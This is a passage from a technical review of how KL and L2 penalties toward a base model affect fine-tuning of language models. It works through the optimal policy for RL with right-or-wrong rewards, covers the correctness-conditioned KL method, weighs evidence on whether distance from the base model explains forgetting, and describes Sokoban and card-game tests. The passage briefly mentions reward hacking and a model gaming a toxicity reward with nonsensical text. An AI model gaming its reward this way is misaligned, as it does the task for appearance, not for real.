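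They also describe a selective anchor that pulls a weight back toward the base only when doing so would not raise the task loss. In the parabola example, moving a weight between θ⁰ and θ* back toward the base always raises the task loss, so the anchor never acts and the weight reaches θ*, as it would without a penalty. The selective anchor avoids reducing accuracy here only because it no longer stops the weight short of the task's optimum.

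### Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

KL penalties are more common in RL than in SFT, because training on reward alone can ruin a language model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give the example of a model that learns to avoid toxic text by producing one nonsensical but harmless sequence. The usual objective is therefore

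average reward − λ × KL(tuned‖base)

They prove that the policy that maximises this objective is

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and this particular policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible choice makes it zero.

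When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/λ) and leaves the others alone before rescaling. Let q now be the base model's success rate, meaning the total probability of all correct responses to a prompt. The tuned model's success rate p then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × exp(1/λ)

At λ = 0.1, training can multiply the odds of success by at most about 22,000. That is enough for a problem the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, but not for one it solves once in a million. The table compares RL with SFT at the same penalty weight. In the SFT columns, q is the base model's probability for the one demonstrated token or response.

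| Base success rate q | RL, reverse KL | SFT, reverse KL | SFT, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.910 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.688 | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.909 |

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how far the best policy must diverge from the base model to reach each success rate. Certain success requires a divergence of log(1/q), where q is the base model's success rate. At λ = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.46 when q is 10⁻², 0.92 when q is 10⁻⁴ and 1.38 when q is 10⁻⁶. Success earns a reward of 1, so on the hardest problem the penalty for certain success exceeds the reward. The penalty limits SFT less on rare answers because SFT's loss, −log p, has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

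The result is very sensitive to the penalty weight. Halving λ to 0.05 raises the success rate on the hardest problem from 0.022 to 0.998. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing the success rate first and calculating the weight from it. A target of 90% requires λ = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. By the same formula, a base success rate of one in a million requires 0.062. Using a single λ for a whole training set therefore sets different targets for problems with different base success rates.

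### Making the penalty weaker where it costs most

One response to this problem is to vary the weight from prompt to prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied a different objective, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. They proved that its best policy has the same form as before, with λ replaced by an effective weight:

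effective λ = λ / [k(1 − p)^(k − 1)]

The penalty's effective weight is lower on hard prompts, where p is small, and higher on easy ones. With k = 4 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.077 for the problem with q = 10⁻⁶ and 0.215 for the problem with q = 10⁻². Solving for p, the success rate rises from 0.022 to 0.31 on the harder problem and falls from 0.996 to 0.51 on the easier one. With four attempts, the model solves the harder problem 78% of the time and the easier one 94% of the time. But a user who asks only once gets a correct answer to the easier problem about half as often as before, so the method shifts the penalty's harm to easier problems without removing it.

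Another approach is to reset the reference, making the current model the new base for the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the penalised problem k times, using each solution as the reference for the next round, gives the same final policy in theory as solving it once with a weight of λ/k. Two rounds at 0.1 would therefore reach the same 0.998 as one round at 0.05. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower weight led to similar scores from the learned reward model, but resets produced a clearly higher true reward. The result therefore also depends on the path taken during training, which the formula for the final policy does not include.

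In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) set the penalty's weight for each sampled response to λ₀ − A, where λ₀ is a starting value and A is the response's relative reward. Better responses therefore get a weaker penalty. If A exceeds λ₀, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the model away from the base model, so whether the term remains a penalty depends on the range to which the researchers clip A.

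### What the formulas leave out

All these calculations treat each prompt, or each position in a demonstration, as a separate problem. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the RL objective is an average over prompts, so a policy that is best for each prompt is best overall. This assumes that the model can change its response to one prompt without affecting its responses to others, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on easy problems may teach the model a method that also solves hard ones, or the pull toward the base model on one prompt may hold back progress on another.

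The formulas also assume that training finds the best policy, but RL may never get close to it. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), a paper on RL for reasoning, points out that if no response in the sampled group is correct, the usual RL algorithms get no learning signal from that prompt, and training stagnates. About 8% of groups of eight contain a correct response when q is 10⁻², but only one in 1,250 does when q is 10⁻⁴, and one in 125,000 when q is 10⁻⁶. The model would therefore learn almost nothing from the hardest problem, even without a penalty. The limit of 0.022 would matter only if training on other prompts first made correct responses to that problem more common. Even then, the limit would not change, because the penalty would still compare the model with the original base.

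For the same reasons, the formulas don't directly explain results on harder variants. In the Sokoban experiments of Lin and colleagues, training includes no 10×10 grids, so neither the SFT loss nor a KL penalty on the training prompts covers them. How the model plays on large grids depends on what carries over from small ones through the shared weights. A penalty could reduce accuracy there by leaving the model with a weaker grasp of the task, or increase it by discouraging a shortcut that works only on small grids.

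Harder variants might suffer more because the chance of error compounds over more steps. If the model kept a 0.91 probability of choosing the right token at each decisive step, it would complete ten such steps 39% of the time and thirty steps 6% of the time. But the probability may not stay the same on a larger puzzle, and greedy decoding would remove the effect. The addition experiment doesn't settle whether harder variants suffer more, because Vassoyan and colleagues trained directly on the longer numbers.

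### Penalising only changes among correct responses

A more fundamental reply to the cost argument is that an ordinary KL penalty restrains the wrong thing. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

KL(base‖tuned) = S + q × C + (1 − q) × W

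- S = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which compares the two models' success rates.
- C is the KL divergence between the models' distributions over correct responses alone.
- W is the same divergence over wrong responses alone.

In the one-token puzzle, forward KL at λ = 0.1 lets the correct token's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.910. The resulting KL divergence is 2.33 nats, all of it from S. C is zero because there is only one correct token, and W is zero because the wrong tokens keep their old proportions. The penalty therefore applies only to the improvement that training is meant to produce.

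CoKL penalises only C. If the base model solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by drawing a diagram, CoKL discourages a change in that ratio but allows both methods to become more common at the expense of wrong answers. The paper proves that for any positive λ, the objective "success rate − λ × C" reaches its maximum when the success rate is 1 and the correct responses keep the base model's proportions. With a full KL penalty in either direction, the best success rate always lies strictly between q and 1. For reverse KL it follows the odds formula above. For forward KL it is

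p = [1 − λ + √((λ − 1)² + 4λq)] / 2

which at λ = 0.1 gives 0.901 for q = 10⁻² and 0.900 for q = 10⁻⁶. The theorem establishes that a gap exists, not that it is large. Under reverse KL at λ = 0.1, the gap for q = 10⁻² is less than half a percentage point.

In practice, CoKL needs a program that can check answers. Before training, the base model answers each prompt in a set eight times, and the method keeps the prompts with at least one correct answer. Each update makes the current model more likely to give the base model's correct answers and less likely to give its own correct answers. These two effects cancel on average when both models have the same distribution over correct answers. If none of the current model's sampled answers to a prompt are correct, only the first effect remains, and the model learns to imitate the base model's correct answers.

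The researchers first tested the method in a simulation with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each type of problem. The starting network assigned about 10% of its probability to the correct actions. Among runs that ended with a success rate near 96%, networks trained with CoKL kept using more of the correct actions than those trained with other penalties.

They then trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, first on mathematics and then on general chat. The maths score in the table is the average of three tests. The chat score comes from a reward model, and higher scores are better. "Correct-only" means imitating the earlier model's correct maths answers without CoKL's second term.

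| Training on chat | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Correct-only forward KL | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
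| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

CoKL matched or slightly exceeded the chat score of unpenalised training at every model size, and it preserved about as much mathematical ability as the forward-KL methods. Full forward KL clearly lowered the chat score only in the smallest model, by 6.4 points. In the largest model, it slightly raised the score.

The paper's main comparison rescales both scores so that the model before chat training and the model trained without a penalty mark the ends of the scale. On this scale, CoKL leads the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On the original scales, its lead in the combined average is 2.4 points for the smallest model and 0.12 for the largest. The chat scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated 240 of the responses without seeing the scores, its ratings agreed with the reward model's scores on about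 75% of the comparisons that were not ties.

These runs don't test the theorem directly, because it assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. The researchers applied the penalties to up to 512 of the old maths prompts and to none of the new chat prompts, so any loss in chat performance must have come through the model weights that both tasks share. The theorem also can't explain the poor results of reverse KL, whose penalty weight was only 0.001. At that weight, the formula gives a gap of practically zero for any plausible q. The researchers had chosen the penalty weight on the 1.7B model, and it evidently didn't suit the 4B model, which lost more maths performance with this penalty than with none.

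Another test supports the argument more directly. The researchers added a term to CoKL that acted whenever the model's success rate on the old maths prompts fell below its earlier level. As the analysis predicts, this interfered with the new task, lowering the chat score on the rescaled measure by 8 points in the smallest model and by 2 to 4 in the two larger ones. It produced no consistent gain in maths.

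CoKL needs an answer-checker, which limits its use for protecting instruction-following. A program can check whether a letter is entirely in lowercase, but not whether a reply to an open-ended request is good.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Some recent RL recipes for reasoning omit the KL penalty. The CoKL paper says that two of them, DAPO and SimpleTIR, do so to encourage exploration. Matrenok and colleagues say the aim is to allow larger changes to the policy, and Dymetman reports the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

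The penalty grows with the number of tokens whose probabilities must change. If a new style of reasoning requires 100 tokens to go from a probability of 0.01 to near certainty, each adds about 4.6 nats, for a total of about 460. Even at λ = 0.001, the penalty is then about 0.46, almost half the reward for a correct answer. The same λ can therefore hinder a change that runs through a long response even if its effect on a one-token decision is negligible.

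Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective distinguishes one correct policy from another. Dymetman points out that with a right-or-wrong reward, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full range of correct answers. The reward also doesn't measure performance on other tasks. In the CoKL experiments, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability when it was trained on chat without a penalty. Practitioners remain divided on whether to use one, and Matrenok and colleagues cite other work which found that a carefully designed KL term improves both reasoning and training stability.

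Keeping a weak penalty doesn't guarantee diversity either. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three-token sequences in which the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the ideal policy would keep all nine in the base model's proportions. But this model chose each token based only on the one before it, so it could not represent that policy. At λ = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at λ = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal distribution but had lower success rates, and at small λ the objective favours success over closeness to the base.

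Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, take the precaution earlier, by training the base model so that its reward stays high even after the worst change a later run could make within a set KL distance. Later fine-tuning can then proceed without a penalty. When they trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code, the models trained this way kept 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than models trained with GRPO. The method requires control over the base model's training, so it doesn't help someone who starts from a published assistant.

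## Does distance from the base model explain forgetting?

The case for a proximity penalty is that narrow fine-tuning moves a model further from its base than the task requires, and that the extra movement damages its other abilities. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models trained with RL stay closer to the base model and forget less than models trained with SFT. Later studies also found that RL usually causes less forgetting, but they differ on how well distance from the base model explains this.

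### SFT forgets more than RL at equal skill

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In mathematics and chemistry, stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the demonstrations for SFT, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. RL used the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its objective had no KL penalty or other term to keep the model near its base.

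A model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so a fair comparison of SFT and RL has to hold accuracy on the new task constant. The researchers trained dozens of models with varied settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. Under RL, the general scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small improvement on the new task came with a large drop in general scores. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with higher general scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

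In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen assistants. They trained each one on IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table covers the two larger assistants. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task in percentage points, and "loss" is the average drop on the other tasks, which included safety tests.

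| Training task | Llama 8B, SFT: gain / loss | Llama 8B, RL | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT also hurt performance on open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even with more passes over the data.

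Models trained with RL still forget some of what they learn. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have already seen older ones in pretraining, which would make them easier to retain. For the four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy right after training on each task was 62.8% with SFT and 59.3% with GRPO, the RL algorithm that the other two groups also used. By the end of the sequence, the averages were 40.3% with SFT and 48.5% with GRPO, so RL lost about half as much accuracy as SFT.

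### One curve for both methods

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. Repeating RL on language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so they used the parity task described earlier, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may output any digit of the same parity. They first trained a small network to do this task and to recognize clothing in pictures. Then they fine-tuned it on the parity task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They trained about 500 networks with each method.

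When they plotted forgetting against the forward KL on the digit images, SFT and RL fell on a single curve. Its R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, was 0.96. In the language models the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They compared forward KL with other candidates in the toy setting only:

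| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 / L2 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Change in weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm (the largest stretch a matrix can cause) | 0.58 |

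A good fit doesn't show that divergence causes forgetting, because a higher learning rate or a longer run could increase both. Another experiment tests causation more directly by changing only which of the correct labels the network learns.

Suppose the base network, shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. A policy that gives each even label 0.2 is always right, and its reverse KL from the base is 0.22 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is also always right, but its reverse KL is 1.83 nats. One of the SFT runs trained the network toward this second policy by labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated, for every image, the fully correct distribution closest to the base and drew SFT labels from it. With these labels, SFT forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off of any method they tried. SFT on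 the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

In the toy setting, narrow SFT moves a network further than the task requires, and choosing a closer solution reduces the damage. This is good evidence for both claims, though the network is far simpler than a language model.

### Why RL stays closer

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways that could explain its smaller divergence. It trains on the model's own samples, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

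| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's current answers are correct. It behaved much like GRPO, which also trains on the model's own answers, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce both reached a given accuracy with less divergence from the base model. The protection therefore comes from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained.

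Their theorem explains why this might happen. With a right-or-wrong reward, each update amounts to two steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and discard the wrong ones. The correct answers that remain keep their relative frequencies, and no other fully correct distribution has a smaller reverse KL from the current policy.
2. Adjust the model to fit these answers.

Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps leads to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point among all the fully correct policies the model can represent. Neural networks generally don't meet one of these conditions, which concerns the shape of the set of policies the model can represent, so the researchers treat the theorem as an explanation of a tendency. The theorem also covers only answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't establish that RL keeps a model's other responses close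 to the base.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data by removing other parts of RL. When they replaced GRPO with a simpler algorithm that doesn't score answers relative to one another, the models learned less but still forgot little in most cases. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to how much the models learned or forgot, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

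They also tested how fresh the data must be. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. For example, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after this training on MMLU. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

The failure with the initial model's answers is surprising given the ideal-label experiment. By the first step of the theorem, correct answers sampled from the base model follow the fully correct distribution closest to that model. But Chen and colleagues had at most five answers per prompt and trained on them repeatedly. The resulting Llama 1B model was far from its base, with a forward KL of 39.3 compared with 4.1 after RL. It probably fitted those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. Good labels alone therefore don't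 guarantee that a language model stays close to its base.

### What the weight distances suggest about L2 anchors

In the toy experiments, large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't report the plain L2 distance, which an L2 anchor penalises. The closest measure in their table, the L1 distance, was the worst predictor of forgetting. The Fisher-weighted distance was a better predictor, at 0.58, but still far worse than KL, even though its Fisher values came from clothing images, the task at risk of being forgotten.

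Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows why size alone is a poor guide. Störk considers a model that computes fixed features of its input and trains only the weights that combine them. With a squared-error loss, and an old task A that the model had learned perfectly, the damage from a later weight change Δ is exactly

forgetting of A = ½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

where Σ_A records how strongly the old task uses each combination of features. Even a large change costs the old task nothing if it involves only features that the task never uses. An L2 anchor, which penalises changes to all weights equally, strongly resists such a change but barely resists a small, harmful one.

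The formula is exact only for fixed features. When all layers train, the features change, and Störk found that predictions based on the original Σ_A could become much less accurate in deep networks. This may also be why the Fisher-weighted distance did only moderately well in the toy setting, since it too describes the network before its features change.

The R² values suggest that an L2 anchor on every weight will often restrict learning without much benefit. They don't prove that an anchor can't work, because they come from runs without one, and a strong enough anchor prevents all forgetting by keeping the weights from moving.

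A penalty on selected weights may do better. Luo and colleagues recorded which weights had changed most during earlier tasks and applied an L1 penalty to further changes in them. In the four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy at the end of the five tasks rose from 55.9% to 67.3%. An L1 penalty on randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, and an L2 penalty on the selected weights gave 57.4%. An L1 penalty tends to hold many weights exactly in place, whereas an L2 penalty permits small changes to all of them, and the researchers think these changes add up. A stronger or weaker L2 penalty might narrow the gap.

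The list is empty when the first task begins, so the method gives no protection in a single fine-tuning run from a published assistant.

The number of changed weights doesn't explain forgetting either. Other researchers had reported that RL changes only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format, in which small updates round to no change. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

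### The dispute over the correlation

Chen and colleagues tested the link between KL and forgetting in their two smallest models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss on other tasks. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27, far below the 0.71 from the earlier language-model experiments. They concluded that the relationship is "still not fully understood".

The correlation of 0.52 pools 18 results from three training tasks with very different KL values, which ranged from 0.4 to 48 for MMLU and from 35 to 1,255 for Countdown. The relationship is much stronger within each task, where the correlation, calculated from the same published figures, is 0.75 for IFEval, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for Countdown. But no single curve relates KL to forgetting across all three tasks. After RL on Countdown, Llama 1B had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while after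 SFT on IFEval it had a smaller KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 points.

Even the correlations within tasks come mostly from the contrast between RL and SFT. Six pairs of SFT runs differ only in whether the answers came from the initial model or from a larger one, and the run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of those pairs. In these data, KL distinguishes RL from SFT very well but hardly distinguishes one SFT run from another, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a penalty for SFT.

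Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, compared variants of fine-tuning. They trained assistants on biomedical text or invented news, then correlated the average KL per token on the training text with drops in score on IFEval and on MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Model and documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
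| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models further from the base forgot less. But each correlation was calculated from only six points, as the researchers point out. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ from zero at the usual 5% significance level, and none of the eight does. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the relationship.

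Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on the news documents lowered its IFEval score by 14.9 points and its MATH score by 25.4, but hardly changed its scores on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. The abilities that suffered were those the model had gained after pretraining. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from that later training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the assistant's score before fine-tuning, which inflates the correlation somewhat, but losses of this size are too large to be noise. They conclude that fine-tuning moves an assistant back toward its pretrained-only version. If so, how much instruction-following a model loses depends on the direction it moves as well as the distance.

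### Direction of the divergence and overlap

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, March 2026) models a policy as a mixture that gives a share β of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new behaviour. This theoretical paper focuses on the distance between the policy and a training target, whereas a proximity penalty measures distance from the base model.

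SFT on new examples alone corresponds to minimising the forward KL from the new behaviour to the policy. When the two behaviours share no outputs, this equals

log [1/(1 − β)] + (error in modelling the new behaviour)

At β = 0.75 the first term is 1.39, and it falls to its minimum of zero only at β = 0, where none of the old behaviour remains. Training therefore removes the old behaviour entirely, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. The paper models RL as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a target that still contains the old behaviour. This keeps the right share of old behaviour and alters that behaviour only to the extent that old and new overlap. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the alteration shrinks exponentially as the distributions move apart.

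The comparison changes both the direction of the KL and the content of the target. Under the paper's formulas, forward KL would also preserve the old behaviour's share of probability if its target contained that behaviour, and the paper proves that mixing old examples into SFT has this effect. The content of the target therefore matters at least as much as the direction. The mathematical model also has no prompts. A real assistant can tell a request for a letter from a puzzle, so it doesn't have to divide a fixed amount of probability between the two.

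Simulations by Chen and colleagues also suggest that the direction of the KL divergence doesn't determine forgetting by itself. When the policy had a single peak, training with forward KL lost slightly less of the old behaviour than training with reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the policy had separate peaks for old and new behaviour, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL lost almost nothing. As the researchers moved the new target further from its starting peak, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

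### Why divergence on task prompts may miss the damage

There is a mathematical guarantee that small divergence prevents forgetting, but it applies to divergence on the old task's prompts. Luo and colleagues proved a version of it, and so did Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*. For a score between 0 and 1,

change in score on the old task ≤ √(½ × KL(base‖tuned) on the old task's prompts)

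Here "base" is the model before training on the new task, and the KL is measured over whole responses. If the KL is 0.02 nats, the average score can change by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. For a 200-token response, that is an average of only 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token and that length, the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the change in score. A large KL on old prompts may be harmless, since the model may only have reworded correct answers.

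Störk shows that, in the special case where the model had fully learned the old task's distribution of answers, the increase in its cross-entropy loss on that task (the loss that SFT minimises) exactly equals the average forward KL on the task's data. Here too, the relevant prompts are those from the old task.

KL on the new task's prompts provides no comparable guarantee. Suppose again that a weight affects the choice between two tokens through an internal signal, which has size 0.1 on a puzzle prompt and 10 on a request for a letter. The base model gives the first token a probability of 0.90 on both prompts. Lowering the weight by 0.5 reduces that probability to 0.895 on the puzzle and 0.06 on the letter. The forward KL is about 0.0001 nats on the puzzle and 2.26 on the letter, so a penalty computed only on puzzle prompts would barely increase.

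Hossen and colleagues use a factor c to compare how sensitive the old and new tasks' outputs are to the same weight change. In the example, c is 10,000 for small changes. They say c is unknown in advance and may be large for unrelated tasks. Their method penalises KL on new-task prompts, but they state that their analysis doesn't show that this penalty bounds forgetting.

KL on digit images may predict the loss of clothing recognition so well because the factor stays roughly constant when the same network learns the same task in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger KL change on the digits pointed closer to the direction that increases the loss on clothing. A factor that is stable within a task but differs between tasks would also fit the results of Chen and colleagues, who found strong correlations within tasks and a weak correlation overall. But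 Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no account of the mechanism, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

Even if low-divergence solutions forget less, adding a penalty to SFT may not find them. In the ideal-label experiment, the labels directed SFT to the closest correct solution. A penalty keeps the original labels and pulls the model toward the base model, including its wrong answers.

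Take the base network that gives each even label 0.16 and each odd label 0.04 when shown a 4, and train it on the label 0 with a forward-KL penalty. The mixture formula from the previous section gives these results, if training can set the probabilities for this image freely:

| Policy for a picture of a 4 | Probability of a correct label | Forward KL from base |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the label 0, λ = 0.1 | 0.982 | 1.73 |
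| Closest policy with the same accuracy | 0.982 | 0.32 |
| SFT on the label 0, λ = 1 | 0.900 | 0.38 |

With λ = 0.1, the network gives the label 0 a probability of 0.92 and is more than five times as far from the base as necessary. Raising λ to 1 removes most of the excess distance, but then one in ten sampled labels is wrong. RL gets the information that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are equally good answers from its reward, but neither the SFT loss nor the penalty contains it.

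Shenfeld and colleagues recommend that training methods explicitly aim for small KL, but they didn't test SFT with a KL penalty. Their toy experiments included a version of RL with a KL penalty, and their language-model experiments used none. Luo and colleagues misread the earlier study when they write that it attributes RL's advantage partly to KL regularisation, because that advantage appeared without a KL penalty.

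Luo and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task's prompts. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks, with each task measured right after training on it and again at the end of the sequence.

| Model and method | After each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4B, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
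| 4B, KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

They conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. But the table shows that forgetting fell by at least 40% in both models. In the smaller model, the penalty reduced learning so much that final accuracy was lower than without it, and forgetting may have fallen partly because the model had learned less. In the larger model, the penalty reduced learning only slightly, and final accuracy improved. These results concern RL, which already tends to stay close to the base, so they are weak evidence of what a penalty would do for SFT.

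A decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one assistant on several narrow tasks, using RL, SFT at many learning rates and stopping points, and SFT with a range of KL penalties on the task prompts. For every saved model, researchers would measure task accuracy, IFEval, and KL from the base on both the task prompts and a varied set of unrelated requests. If divergence on task prompts causes forgetting, penalised and unpenalised models should fall on the same curve of forgetting against divergence within each task. If penalised models forget more than unpenalised models with the same divergence, the penalty is lowering divergence without reducing forgetting by a matching amount.

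Another group of runs would penalise divergence only on requests unrelated to the task and different from those used for testing. If these models kept their IFEval scores despite a large divergence on the task prompts, that divergence would not be the cause of forgetting. All comparisons would have to be at equal task accuracy, because stopping SFT early also keeps a model close to its base, and a penalty is worth its extra computation only if it does better than early stopping.

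## Penalties tested on renamed instructions and harder puzzles

In an appendix to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues tested proximity penalties in SFT directly. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on two kinds of puzzle, with a KL penalty, an L2 anchor or neither. They then tested each model on new puzzles of the training kind, puzzles with changed instructions and harder puzzles.

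Their tables give success rates on these puzzles, but not distances from the base model or scores on a general test such as IFEval. The experiment therefore tests only part of the case for a penalty: whether a penalised model follows a changed instruction in the task it was fine-tuned on, and how much accuracy it loses.

### The two puzzles and their variants

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The model receives the grid drawn in text characters and gives one move at a time, receiving the new grid after each move. It succeeds if every box is on a marked square within 30 moves. A search program supplied the moves for the training examples.

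General Points is a card game. The model receives four cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Its answer, in JSON, also lists the cards and their values. In the training prompt, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. For example, a correct formula for two kings and two fours is (10 × 10 − 4) / 4.

The instruction variants change the value of the face cards. If kings count as 5, the same hand needs a different formula, such as 5 × 5 − 4 / 4. If they count as 7, one solution is 7 × (4 − 4 / 7). A changed instruction is therefore harder to handle in General Points than in Sokoban. A Sokoban model that knows the right move only has to write "1" instead of "up", but a General Points model has to solve a new arithmetic problem and may fail even if it reads the instruction correctly.

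| Test | Sokoban | General Points |
|---|---|---|
| Training kind | 6×6 grid, one box, moves called up, down, left and right | Four cards, face cards worth 10 |
| Instruction variants | Moves called A to D, 1 to 4, or a mixture of symbols | Face cards all worth 5, or all worth 7 |
| Mixed variants | None | Face cards all worth 12, or worth 11, 12 and 13 |
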